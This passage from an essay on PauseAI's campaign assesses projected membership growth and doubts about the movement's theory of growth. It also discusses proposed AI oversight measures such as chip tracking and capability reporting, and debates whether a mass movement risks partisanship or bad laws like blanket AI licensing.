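or about 10,600 people in February 2029 and a million in December 2032. The critic, a reader of *One year of PauseAI UK*, made much the same point about volunteers, and calculated that the branch would need about six years to reach the 10,000 it hopes for. If the November figure of 1,000 is right, growth has been faster, with a doubling about every five months. That would still put the million in early 2031.

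PauseAI's explanation for this growth is also doubtful. It assumes that people need different amounts of evidence to become worried about superhuman AI, and that these amounts follow a bell curve, so more people become worried as AI improves. But 60 per cent of British people already supported a ban in 2023, when protests were tiny. Since most people were already worried, the size of PauseAI's crowds must depend mainly on something else.

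Crowds can grow much faster than this, as Leipzig's did in 1989, though many of those marchers had been staying away out of fear. Asking for measures that need less public pressure may be more realistic. Barnett recommends that governments track AI chips, require companies to report what their models can do, protect whistleblowers and keep chip factories concentrated in a few countries. Most of these measures would place no noticeable burden on voters. None would halt AI development, but they would keep a halt possible if a larger movement or a frightened government wanted one later. Few people would march for a chip register, but the freeze campaign also achieved most through an intermediate step, which was getting arms talks started early.

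### Whether a larger movement would help

Some people who worry about superintelligence would rather the public stayed out of it. They fear that a mass movement will make AI a partisan issue, as happened with climate change in the United States, and that half of Congress will then oppose any restriction. There are early signs of this. Trump opposes slowing down, the best-known bill comes from a democratic socialist, and most of the walkout's partners are groups that Republicans already dislike. But the public hasn't divided in the same way. Ortutay and Sanders found concern about the speed of AI in both parties.

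They also fear bad rules. A musician at the February march suggested to Transformer that governments license AI so that people could use it only for legitimate purposes. Licensing would burden millions of ordinary users without preventing a company from training a more dangerous model in private. The Sanders bill, by contrast, would go too far if the headline in Reason is right that it would make today's AI criminal. Such a law would probably lose public support quickly, and might cause narrower restrictions to fail too.

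PauseAI's British branch replies that it is designed to avoid both dangers. It uses politically neutral language, campaigns on a single issue and recruits many people who have never been activists. It also thinks its name protects it from drifting towards weaker or less relevant demands. This is a reasonable defence of PauseAI, but it can't control what a broader movement asks for. It also encourages people who worry about jobs or autonomous weapons to go on to consider extinction, and some will stay focused on jobs.

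The critics have to explain how restraint would happen without the public. Experts had been briefing politicians about the dangers of AI for years before September 2026, and the American government still had no law that could stop a training run. Quiet persuasion works best when a leader already wants to act, as Gorbachev did when he listened to physicists, and Trump has said that he doesn't want to. Until January 2029, the movement's best chance in Washington is probably to make some Republicans in Congress as worried about AI as their voters are, and a coalition made up mostly of their opponents would find that hard.
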